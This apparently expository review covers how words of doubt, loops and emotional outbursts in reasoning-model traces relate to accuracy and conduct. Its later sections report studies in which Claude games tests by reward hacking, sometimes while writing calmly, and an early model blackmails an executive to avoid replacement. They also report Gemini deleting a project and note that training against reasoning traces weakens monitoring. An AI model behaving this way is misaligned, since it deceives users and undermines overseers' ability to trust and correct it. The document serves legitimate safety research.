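A sentence's importance is zero if the sentence has no effect on the answers. If there is only one wrong answer and a sentence raises the share of right answers from 50% to 80%, its importance is 0.32 bits. A sentence that lowers the share from 50% to 20% has the same importance, so the measure shows how much a sentence affects the answers but not whether it helps.

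The design deals with both problems with the Princeton comparison. All the runs share the same question and the same work up to that point, and can differ only from the next sentence on, so a trace that is already going wrong is going wrong in both groups.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten MATH problems. The sentences with the most effect on the final answer were those that set out a plan and those that managed uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" or a decision to backtrack. Calculations and recalled facts had less effect.

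When the model had to answer at once instead, as in Zhao and colleagues' work, calculations ranked highest. The model and traces were the same, so the difference must come from the method. A plan changes what the model will write but gives it no new result to answer with. A calculation supplies a result, but once the plan is written, the model would probably do that calculation anyway, perhaps in other words.

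One trace shows the difference. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls steadily. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, and that share rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 bits, and the model eventually works out that its first answer had counted a leading zero. An immediate answer at sentence 13 would miss this correction because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

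Ballon and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave a stronger model partial traces that had led another model to a wrong answer. Given the first 20% of such a trace on GPQA-Diamond, the stronger model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 43% to 68% if it could first continue reasoning. Tests that require an immediate answer can therefore miss much of a model's ability to recover.

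*Thought Anchors* is the best evidence so far that sentences of doubt can redirect a trace, but it is a small study. Its main results come from one model and ten problems, which Bogdan and colleagues chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence can most affect the answer on such problems. They also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of the continuations gave the same answer. Much of the commentary in R1-style traces comes after that point, when the model keeps rechecking a result it already has. And a sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" makes a claim about the work in addition to the marker "Wait", so the result doesn't show that "Wait" alone would have the same effect.

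The model's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens, provide supporting evidence. Some concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which tend to be plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. But the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22, and a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets.

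### When the first answer stands

If a change of mind is real, the answer should sometimes change with it. Ballon and colleagues made their models answer after each tenth of the trace, whether or not the text announced any change. Most answers that changed between the start and the end went from wrong to right. Answers went from right to wrong on 7% to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions.

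*First Try Matters* measures a narrower kind of change, from the first answer the model writes down to a different one. As noted earlier, the model usually keeps its first answer. The two results are compatible, because a model's preferred answer may change a good deal before it first writes one down and little afterwards. However, the studies used different kinds of questions, and an answer forced at the very start is closer to a guess than to an opinion that the model later gives up.

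*First Try Matters* also found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500, the models reached a first answer early and then rechecked it repeatedly. On AIME, they used more of the trace to reach a first answer and proposed fewer answers after it. This reverses the pattern in the worked example, where the remark appeared mostly on hard problems. Counting rechecks after an answer can therefore make reflection look helpful, because most of them come from easy problems, while counting abandoned approaches can make it look harmful.

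## Whether the words predict a right answer

If a model writes "I'm stuck" mostly on hard problems, a reader can take the remark as a sign that the answer may be wrong, even if the remark had no effect on the reasoning. But the reader can also see the question and the length of the trace, so the remark is useful only if it helps predict errors better than those do alone. Words of doubt appear more often in traces that end in a wrong answer, but the link is usually weak, and in some cases it appears only because traces with wrong answers tend to be longer.

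### Words that go with wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, examined the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet word by word. They used two very different tests. Omni-MATH has 4,428 mathematics problems, of which the models solved about 70%. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has extremely hard questions from many subjects, and the models got about 9% of the 2,088 they were asked right. For each common word $w$, the relative accuracy is

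$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid \text{trace contains } w)}{P(\text{right})}$$

A value below 1 means the model did worse than usual when the word appeared. The table gives some of the values with their margins of error.

| Word | R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | R1, HLE | Claude, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.29 | 0.76 ± 0.23 |
| stuck | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.29 | 0.81 ± 0.32 |
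| hard | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.25 | 0.85 ± 0.24 |
| probably | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.25 | 0.76 ± 0.22 |
| position | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.20 | 0.82 ± 0.18 |

R1 solved 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems overall, but only about 30% of those where its trace contained "guess". The same word was a much weaker sign of a wrong answer in Claude's traces. On HLE, the margins of error are so wide that some of these words may be unrelated to wrong answers.

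"Position" expresses no doubt, yet it scores about as low as "probably". It likely indicates a type of problem. R1 solved 58% of the problems in discrete mathematics, where positions and arrangements are common, which is 0.80 times its overall accuracy. The field alone doesn't explain why "guess" and "stuck" score so low in R1's traces, but these words could still indicate the hardest problems within each field.

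"Wait" and "hmm" are not among the words that consistently went with wrong answers. They could still be linked to wrong answers, because the measure can't detect such a link for a word that appears in almost every trace. If 98% of R1's Omni-MATH traces contained "wait", the word's relative accuracy would be at least 0.99, however often it appeared in the wrong ones.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from 25 of the words whether an answer was right. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where guessing scores 50%, it was correct 68% of the time on Omni-MATH and 61% on HLE. A simpler rule, which rejects an answer if any of the five most harmful words appears in the trace, scored 65% and 61%. Trace length was the least useful feature they tried, and adding it made the network worse.

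The rule is less useful to a reader than these figures suggest, because in practice the models don't get half their answers right and half wrong. At their usual accuracy, an answer that passed the five-word rule would be right about 81% of the time on Omni-MATH but only about 14% on HLE.

The models' stated confidence seemed almost useless by comparison, scoring 51% on both tests. It was certainly badly calibrated, differing from the actual accuracy on HLE by 78 points for R1 and 85 for Claude. But the comparison with the words is unfair, because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues converted each stated confidence into a prediction by flipping a coin with that probability of "right". Suppose a model states 95% confidence in all its right answers and 85% in all its wrong ones. A cut-off at 90% would separate them perfectly, but coin flips would give a prediction of "right" for 85% of the wrong answers.

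### Long traces contain more of every word

A 2,000-word trace with one "maybe" per hundred words contains 20, and a 500-word trace at the same rate contains five. Since long traces are more often wrong, counting "maybe" would predict errors even if the word had nothing to do with doubt.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested whether the number of expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500 predicts whether the answer is right. It used AUROC, the same scale Zhang and colleagues used for their probe, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The count scored 0.807, but with the effect of response length removed, it scored 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Length alone scored between 0.838 and 0.929 in the eight models tested, and it worked just as well in models without reasoning training.

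Length may also explain part of the results for "guess" and "stuck", since a longer trace has more chances to include any given word. On Omni-MATH, R1's accuracy fell by 6.2 points for every additional 1,000 words. But on HLE, length did not predict accuracy and the words still predicted it somewhat better than chance, so length can't explain all of the results.

The share of sentences that contain a hedge, such as "might" or "perhaps", is a measure that adjusts for length. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy on Omni-MATH was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On HLE, the correlations were −0.10 for R1 and −0.04 for Claude. The strongest of these accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether answers were right. The median share was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on HLE, the harder test, so hedging indicates how hard a test is better than it indicates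 whether a particular answer is right.

### Comparing traces for the same problem

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the right and wrong responses among 100 drawn for each question, to remove the effect of difficulty. In two models distilled from R1, the wrong responses contained more hedges, and more words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", relative to their length. This is better evidence than a raw count that the words carry some information about how an attempt is going.

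However, it is hard to tell how much information the markers carry about whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the markers and report F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. If "right" is the positive class and 76% of the answers are right, a classifier that always predicts "right" also scores 0.86. They don't give the share of right answers, so the scores don't show how much, if anything, their classifier learned from the markers.

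Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured reviewing rather than the words that signal it. They collected 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate science questions, from ten models including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss. A language model labelled each passage as progress if it produced something that later steps relied on, or as review if it checked, restated or undid earlier work. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in review passages. When the researchers labelled 30 long traces themselves, they classed 64% of the text as review.

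The researchers subtracted the question's average review ratio and average accuracy from each trace's own values, then correlated the differences. In most models, traces with more review than usual for the question were less often right. This pattern was clearest on hard mathematics problems and mixed on easier ones, where some DeepSeek models did better with more review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics as a whole.

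Feng and colleagues scored every review passage on whether the check had a stated reason, such as a mismatch between two results, or was made just "to be safe". They found no consistent relation between this score and accuracy, so a reader can't assume that a check that sounds well motivated is a better sign of a right answer.

The share of steps that belong to abandoned lines of reasoning, called the failed-step fraction, was a better predictor. A higher fraction went with lower accuracy in all ten models on both sets of questions. Earlier, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview change approach more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

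Feng and colleagues also sampled 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. Picking by length or review ratio usually helped less. The result shows that the failed-step fraction predicts correctness. They call it causal evidence, but they only chose among finished traces, so it doesn't show that abandoned steps cause errors.

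A second experiment tested cause more directly by deleting an abandoned branch from traces that had ended in a wrong answer and letting the model continue. This raised its chance of reaching the right answer by 8 to 14 percentage points. Because the experiment used only failed traces, it probably selected the branches that had done the most harm.

### Hedges as a measure of confidence

The absence of hedges may be more informative than their presence. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares the number of hedges in a trace with the number of phrases that announce a check. Across seven models and three datasets, traces with no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, but only about a quarter of traces had none. The paper's other figures imply an overall accuracy of 80.5%. If that figure covers the same traces, those with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. Many of the traces without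 hedges were probably short ones on easy questions.

The wording of the final answer is a weaker predictor of whether it is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Answers without a hedge were wrong 40.2% of the time, and hedging predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Asking another model to read the trace doesn't solve the problem. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six ways of getting a confidence score. Three asked the reasoning model for a score alongside its answer, and three gave the finished trace to a judge model. The judge told to look for expressions of certainty and doubt consistently did worst.

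Words can also reflect a model's confidence accurately and still predict correctness badly, if the confidence itself predicts correctness badly. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, using nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They defined confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option at the end of the trace, and estimated which phrases went with high or low confidence.

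In a Qwen model distilled from R1, "really stuck" was strongly associated with low confidence. But in a separate regression that predicted correctness, that phrase had no weight, and almost none of the others on the list did either. The model's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.502. In the other five reasoning models, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.19 to 0.42 across the six models.

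"Wait" was linked to higher confidence in a Llama model distilled from R1, as was "answer wait let double", which looks like the start of a check on a finished answer. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that many uses of "wait" come after the model has found the answer. The text of the paper reporting these links says that "perhaps" raises confidence in both R1-distilled models, but its table shows a strong negative link in both.

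Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the five phrases most closely linked to high confidence. They report better calibration "without drops in performance", but the Llama model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%. Telling the Qwen model to use the phrases improved its calibration slightly more than telling it to avoid them, so changing the prompt may have mattered more than the phrases.

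### "Good" and other words of approval

In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown of OpenAI described watching a model work on proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said the model would write "good" a lot when it was really confident and add many question marks when it was unsure. His colleague Sheryl Hsu recalled "the dreaded 'Seems hard'", which came up often on problem six.

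This is an anecdote about one unreleased model. Brown was also talking about confidence, and said he couldn't tell from the words whether a proof was right. To find out whether "good" predicts a correct proof, someone would have to count how often it appears in failed proofs as well as in successful ones.

Few studies have tested whether approval words predict a right answer, and there seem to be no published figures for "Good" or "Perfect". Vanhoyweghen and colleagues looked for any word that consistently went with higher accuracy and found only "so", which they attribute to chance. Ozaki and colleagues found that "yes" went with higher confidence in the R1-distilled Qwen model and "sure" in the Llama one, but neither word helped to predict correctness. "Sure" is hard to interpret because their word lists seem to leave out common short words, so it could come from "I'm sure", "I'm not sure"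 or "let me make sure".

There is reason to expect approval to be less informative than doubt. Feng and colleagues stopped traces at several points, sampled answers, and found that models had usually settled on one answer by the end, whether it was right or wrong. A model that writes "Good" when it has settled would therefore also write it after many wrong answers.

A cheerful tone may also be a habit of a particular model. When Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had another model rate the emotional tone of each trace, Claude's traces tended to become more positive as they went on, and R1's slightly more negative. Yet Claude was a little less accurate than R1 on Omni-MATH, and its stated confidence was further from its accuracy on both tests.

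### Repeated words and endless loops

A model can repeat itself so much that it never finishes. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if any string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The string didn't have to include "wait", and the loops in the paper's examples consist of restated facts and repeated mistakes.

All the reasoning models tested looped on AIME problems at low temperature. At temperature zero, where a model always writes the most likely token, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in about 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

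Pipis and colleagues suggest that looping begins when a model can't identify the right next step but always has an easy alternative. In one of their artificial tasks, a small model had to choose among five paths from a starting point. Its training examples took the correct path 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the five paths, it gives each a probability of $0.7/5 = 0.14$. Going back has a probability of 0.3, which makes it the most likely step, so at temperature zero the model takes it every time. Repetition then makes further repetition more likely.

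"Wait, let me reread the problem" is easy to write for much the same reason, since it is plausible almost anywhere and requires no new idea. Pipis and colleagues didn't test that phrase, but their explanation would fit the sharp rise in "wait" that Kou and colleagues saw in OLMo-3 at a lower temperature.

A verbatim loop is a much stronger warning than a single "Wait", since a trace that is still looping when it runs out of space has no answer. But the warning comes late, and loops mostly disappear at higher temperatures. At those temperatures, the small models wrote longer traces than QwQ-32B without visibly looping, so the absence of a loop doesn't mean the reasoning was efficient.

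### From one model or task to another

The neural network that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained on HLE was correct 61% of the time on Omni-MATH, and the one trained on Omni-MATH was correct 62% of the time on HLE. The second test was not really new in either case, because the researchers had chosen the 25 words for their association with errors on both tests and in both models. The results are therefore weaker evidence of transfer between very different tests than they seem.

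Other results are less encouraging. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the forecasts based on length became worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions for all eight models, with AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220. *CoRA* (2026) predicted correctness from the surface wording of traces. After training to make a model's reasoning match its confidence, AUROC reached 0.741 on mathematics questions for one Qwen model, but many scores on medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60.

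Ozaki and colleagues also found that some phrases went with high confidence in one model but had no link to confidence, or a negative one, in another. Longer reviews went with lower accuracy in most of the models Feng and colleagues studied, but not in Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics.

A rule that works for a model on one test can fail for the same model on another. Picking the trace with the least review helped Qwen models on AIME 2025, but it reduced their accuracy to zero on a set of older competition problems. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen those problems in training. Accuracy of exactly zero might also mean that the selected traces were broken or empty.

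Anyone who wants to use the words as a warning therefore has to check them again for each model and each kind of task. *SELFDOUBT* does part of this by setting its scale from 90 traces for each new model. Those traces don't need marked answers, which makes the adjustment easy, but without marked answers it can't test whether hedging goes with errors in that model.

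## Outbursts of distress and triumph, and the conduct that follows

Reasoning models sometimes go beyond "maybe" and "I'm stuck" and write in capitals, swear at a problem or celebrate a success. Such outbursts are too rare to reveal much about accuracy in general, but experiments on one of Anthropic's models suggest that they can accompany conduct that matters more than a wrong answer, such as cheating on a test. In the same experiments, the model also cheated while writing calmly, so a trace without outbursts is only weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

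### Computing 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a behaviour that the company calls answer thrashing. In the example, the model is calculating the area $S$ of a triangle and reaches $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, so $S$ is 24, but it writes 48. It points out the error, works out 24 again and writes 48 again. Its comments include "AAGGH. I keep writing 48" and, later, "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN." It also suggests that a demon has possessed it. It then derives 24 once more and gives 48 as its final answer.

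Anthropic traces this to an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem listed 48, so reinforcement learning rewarded the model for a wrong answer. The company often saw thrashing on problems with faulty keys. Results from two tools supported this explanation. An attribution graph, which traces an output back to the features that contributed to it, led from the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. An activation oracle, which describes activations in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" for a token in the question. The model had apparently memorized the wrong answer but kept calculating the right one.

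The model described its behavior correctly but misidentified the cause. It could say "I keep writing 48" just by reading back its own text, without special access to an internal state. It blamed a demon, as a person might for a typing error, when the cause was a faulty answer key.

The model also kept making the error after first complaining about it, so noticing a mistake does not always lead to a correction. This is only one transcript, though. According to *Answer Thrashing*, Claude Mythos Preview usually recovers from such loops but occasionally gives up and returns an empty answer.

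Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features related to emotion. Researchers interpret such features by examining the passages that activate them most and the words they make more likely. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of mistakes was active in many of the same transcripts, and one for frustration was active in some of them. The frustration feature was also active when the model was merely stuck. In one case, the model tried to evaluate an integral $I$, arrived at $I = I$ and wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!"

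The panic feature was active in many long traces that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement-learning episodes, excluding spurious activations. Features of this kind often respond to vocabulary, but this one can't be responding only to distressed words if it is active in traces without them. However, calm traces contain no outward sign of panic to check the label against, so the feature might represent something less dramatic there, such as difficulty.

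### Outbursts in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports how often similar behaviour occurred during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The company sampled transcripts at regular intervals and graded them for frustration, swearing and sustained uncertainty, defined as committing to an answer and then reversing it at least ten times.

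Sustained uncertainty never exceeded 4% in Opus 5 but exceeded 10% early in Opus 4.8's training. High expressed distress was more frequent in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8, but it peaked at 0.2%, compared with 0.4% in Mythos 5. Expressed frustration declined over training in all three models.

One probability question had two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. Opus 5 switched answers 30 times, wrote "ARGH" repeatedly and put the odds at "maybe 55-45 for one or the other depending on my mood". In the similar triangle example, the conflict was instead between a calculation and a memorized mistake. Here the outburst was a reasonable sign of an unresolved choice, and no misconduct accompanied the outburst in either case.

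Anthropic also ran an automated tool on about 40,000 conversations from each of two products. The tool labelled 3.8% of Opus 5's conversations on the chat site and 2.4% of its coding sessions as negative in tone. Task failure accounted for 94.1% of the negative conversations and nearly all of the negative coding sessions.

Tasks with a negative tone therefore usually fail, but these figures don't show what share of all failed tasks have one. If most failed tasks end in a neutral tone, a reader who relies on complaints to spot failures will miss most of them. The tool may also have rated the tone as negative partly because the task failed.

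### How the emotion vectors were made

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic examined the states behind such outbursts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experienced that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

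The researchers then fed the stories back to the model and averaged its activations in each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ over all its stories, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The subtraction removed what the stories have in common, including the fact that they are stories. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral text. They measured "desperate" at a token by computing how far the activations there point along the "desperate" vector.

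One test of whether such a vector detects only emotional words used messages that differed in a single number, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The "afraid" reading just before the model's reply rose as the dose increased to dangerous levels. Since only the number changed, the vector was responding to what the number meant.

The vectors are "local", meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, not a lasting mood. While the model writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions. Readings just before a reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during it, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A high "desperate" reading therefore partly indicates that desperate text is coming. If that were all it indicated, it would add little to what a reader could learn from the text.

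Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions because they influence behaviour, but none of the results described here shows whether a model feels anything.

### Cheating with and without an outburst

Anthropic's own account of its study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that relied on it. The shortcut passed the tests but would fail on lists without that property. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task.

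The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. This pattern alone doesn't show that the state caused the cheating, since repeated failure could have caused both.

Activation steering tests more directly whether these vectors cause cheating. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it cheat less. The cheating rate ranged from roughly 5% to roughly 70% across the settings for "desperate". This is good evidence that the vectors affect conduct, because a general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to raise the rate with one vector and lower it with the other.

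The two ways of increasing cheating had different effects on the text. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated with obvious outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model cheated while its reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion.

After one successful cheat, the model wrote "YES! ALL TESTS PASSED!" The tests had passed, but the program didn't do what the user had asked for, so the celebration wasn't a sign of good work. The remark may express only confidence, like "Good" in a mathematical proof.

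These steering experiments test the state behind the words, not the words. Weakening "calm" changed both the language and the conduct, so the outburst could have been a by-product. To find out whether "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" makes cheating more likely, researchers would have to insert the sentence into an unsteered trace, or block such sentences while keeping "calm" weak. But cheating also occurred without outbursts, so the words aren't necessary for the conduct. The result fits the indicator view, though the indicator is often absent.

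Suppose a model cheats on 20% of a set of impossible tasks. It has an outburst in 30% of the runs where it cheats and in 2% of the runs where it doesn't.

| What the reader sees | Chance that the model cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| An outburst | 79% |
| No outburst | 15% |

The outburst is a strong warning, but its absence lowers the estimated chance of cheating by only five percentage points. The warning is also weaker where cheating is rare. If the model cheats in one run out of a thousand and the other rates stay the same, an outburst raises the chance of cheating to only about 1.5%. On ordinary mathematics problems, where there may be nothing to gain by cheating, "ARGH" is usually better read as a sign of difficulty.

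### Other emotions and other outcomes

The researchers found similar effects in a test of blackmail. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It chose blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Weakening "calm" produced lines such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

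Moderately strengthening "anger" increased blackmail, but at higher strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if it had removed a hesitation. A lack of anxious language therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is safe, because a less anxious state can make harmful behavior more likely.

A high reading on Claude's "desperate" vector does not always lead to harm. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes a case in which the vector became active when Claude had used much of its computing budget. Claude wrote "I need to be efficient" and continued with its remaining tasks. An alarm based on this vector would sometimes go off during useful work.

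Anthropic nevertheless suggests monitoring the vectors during training and use, so that a spike prompts a closer look at the output. This could catch some of the calm-sounding cheating that a reader of the trace would miss, but it requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics accused the company of treating technical functions as human experience. That objection applies more to the vectors' names than to the steering results, since the "desperate" vector would be just as useful for monitoring if it were labeled with a number.

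A trace can also be calm because training has discouraged other kinds of text. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reward that depends on the trace can teach a model to leave out whatever scores badly. The error may not have penalized outbursts, and Opus 4.6 still produced them, but it makes the wording of these models' traces less reliable evidence.

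### Distress spirals in Gemma and Gemini

Google's Gemini and its open-weight Gemma models show distress in their replies to users as well. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models mostly impossible number puzzles, along with some factual questions and ordinary requests. The user rejected whatever the model replied, often with a neutral "No, that's not right. Try again." Each conversation had three to eight turns.

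Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. A second model rescored 260 of them and was within one point of Claude's score in 78% of cases.

More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma-3-27B reached a score of 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its most extreme replies broke down into fragments and rows of sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticized itself, apologizing for its "astounding inability to solve this puzzle", but remained coherent.

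Claude's highest-scoring replies contained little more than an occasional word in capitals. Yet Anthropic's transcripts show that Claude models can have extreme outbursts in their reasoning during training. A low rate of outbursts in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another, and a composed reply doesn't mean the reasoning behind it was composed.

Soligo and colleagues compared base models with their finished versions to see where the difference between families comes from. They took the openings of frustrated Gemma replies, had Claude paraphrase them to remove Gemma's style, and had each model continue them. From a neutral opening on a number puzzle, the finished Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%. The finished versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. All three base models had shown similar, fairly low levels of frustration on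 these puzzles. This fits the incidental view of where such language comes from.

There is less evidence about conduct. Soligo and colleagues mention reports of Gemini "deleting the entire project" after an apparent crisis of self-worth. In their own tests, Gemini Flash sometimes refused to continue and told the user it would no longer respond to "Wrong" or "Incorrect". But they say the tests mostly produced self-deprecation rather than changes in behaviour, and they didn't measure whether distressed replies led to more cheating.

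### Training the distress away

Telling Gemma to stay calm helped only partly. With reassuring messages throughout a three-turn conversation, its average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more. Training it on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary examples, didn't help.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, worked much better. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle. Across their tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and it fell even on questions that had nothing to do with numbers. The training didn't remove every emotional remark. One of the calm replies used in training, which the judge had scored at 0, contained the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase."

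The trained model did as well as before on mathematics, science and general reasoning tests. This suggests that Gemma doesn't need distressed language to solve problems, but the evidence is weak. Severe frustration mostly appears after several rejections, so a standard test question may produce little of it even in the original model.

The training was better at preventing spirals than at stopping ones that had already begun. The researchers cut off extremely frustrated replies 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had the trained model continue them. Its continuations still scored 5 or more 38% of the time, about as often as the base model's.

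This experiment comes closer than the steering experiments to testing whether the words themselves have an effect. The model had the same parameters as in the test where it scored 0.3%, but distressed text had now been inserted, which made further distress far more likely. An outburst can therefore help sustain itself. But the inserted passages also contained failed attempts at the puzzle, which may account for part of the effect. The experiment measured only further distress, so it doesn't show that an outburst leads to worse answers or to cheating.

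Training of this kind could teach a model to hide a state without removing it, and Soligo and colleagues looked for signs of this in two ways. First, they restricted the training to particular layers. Training only the last 20 layers wasn't enough to remove the distress, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer. If the training had affected only the final choice of words, training the late layers should have been enough.

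Second, they estimated the emotions in the middle layers by measuring how strongly the activations there favoured about 1,200 emotion words. In frustrated conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original Gemma and about 0.5 in the trained one. The trained model's readings were lower even when it processed the original's distressed replies.

Both results suggest that the training reduced the state as well as its expression, but the second measure detects an emotion only through a tendency to produce emotion words, and the researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect. In the cheating experiments, strengthening "desperate" sometimes changed what Claude did without visibly changing its tone. The measure could therefore indicate calm even when a state was affecting a model's code but not its vocabulary.
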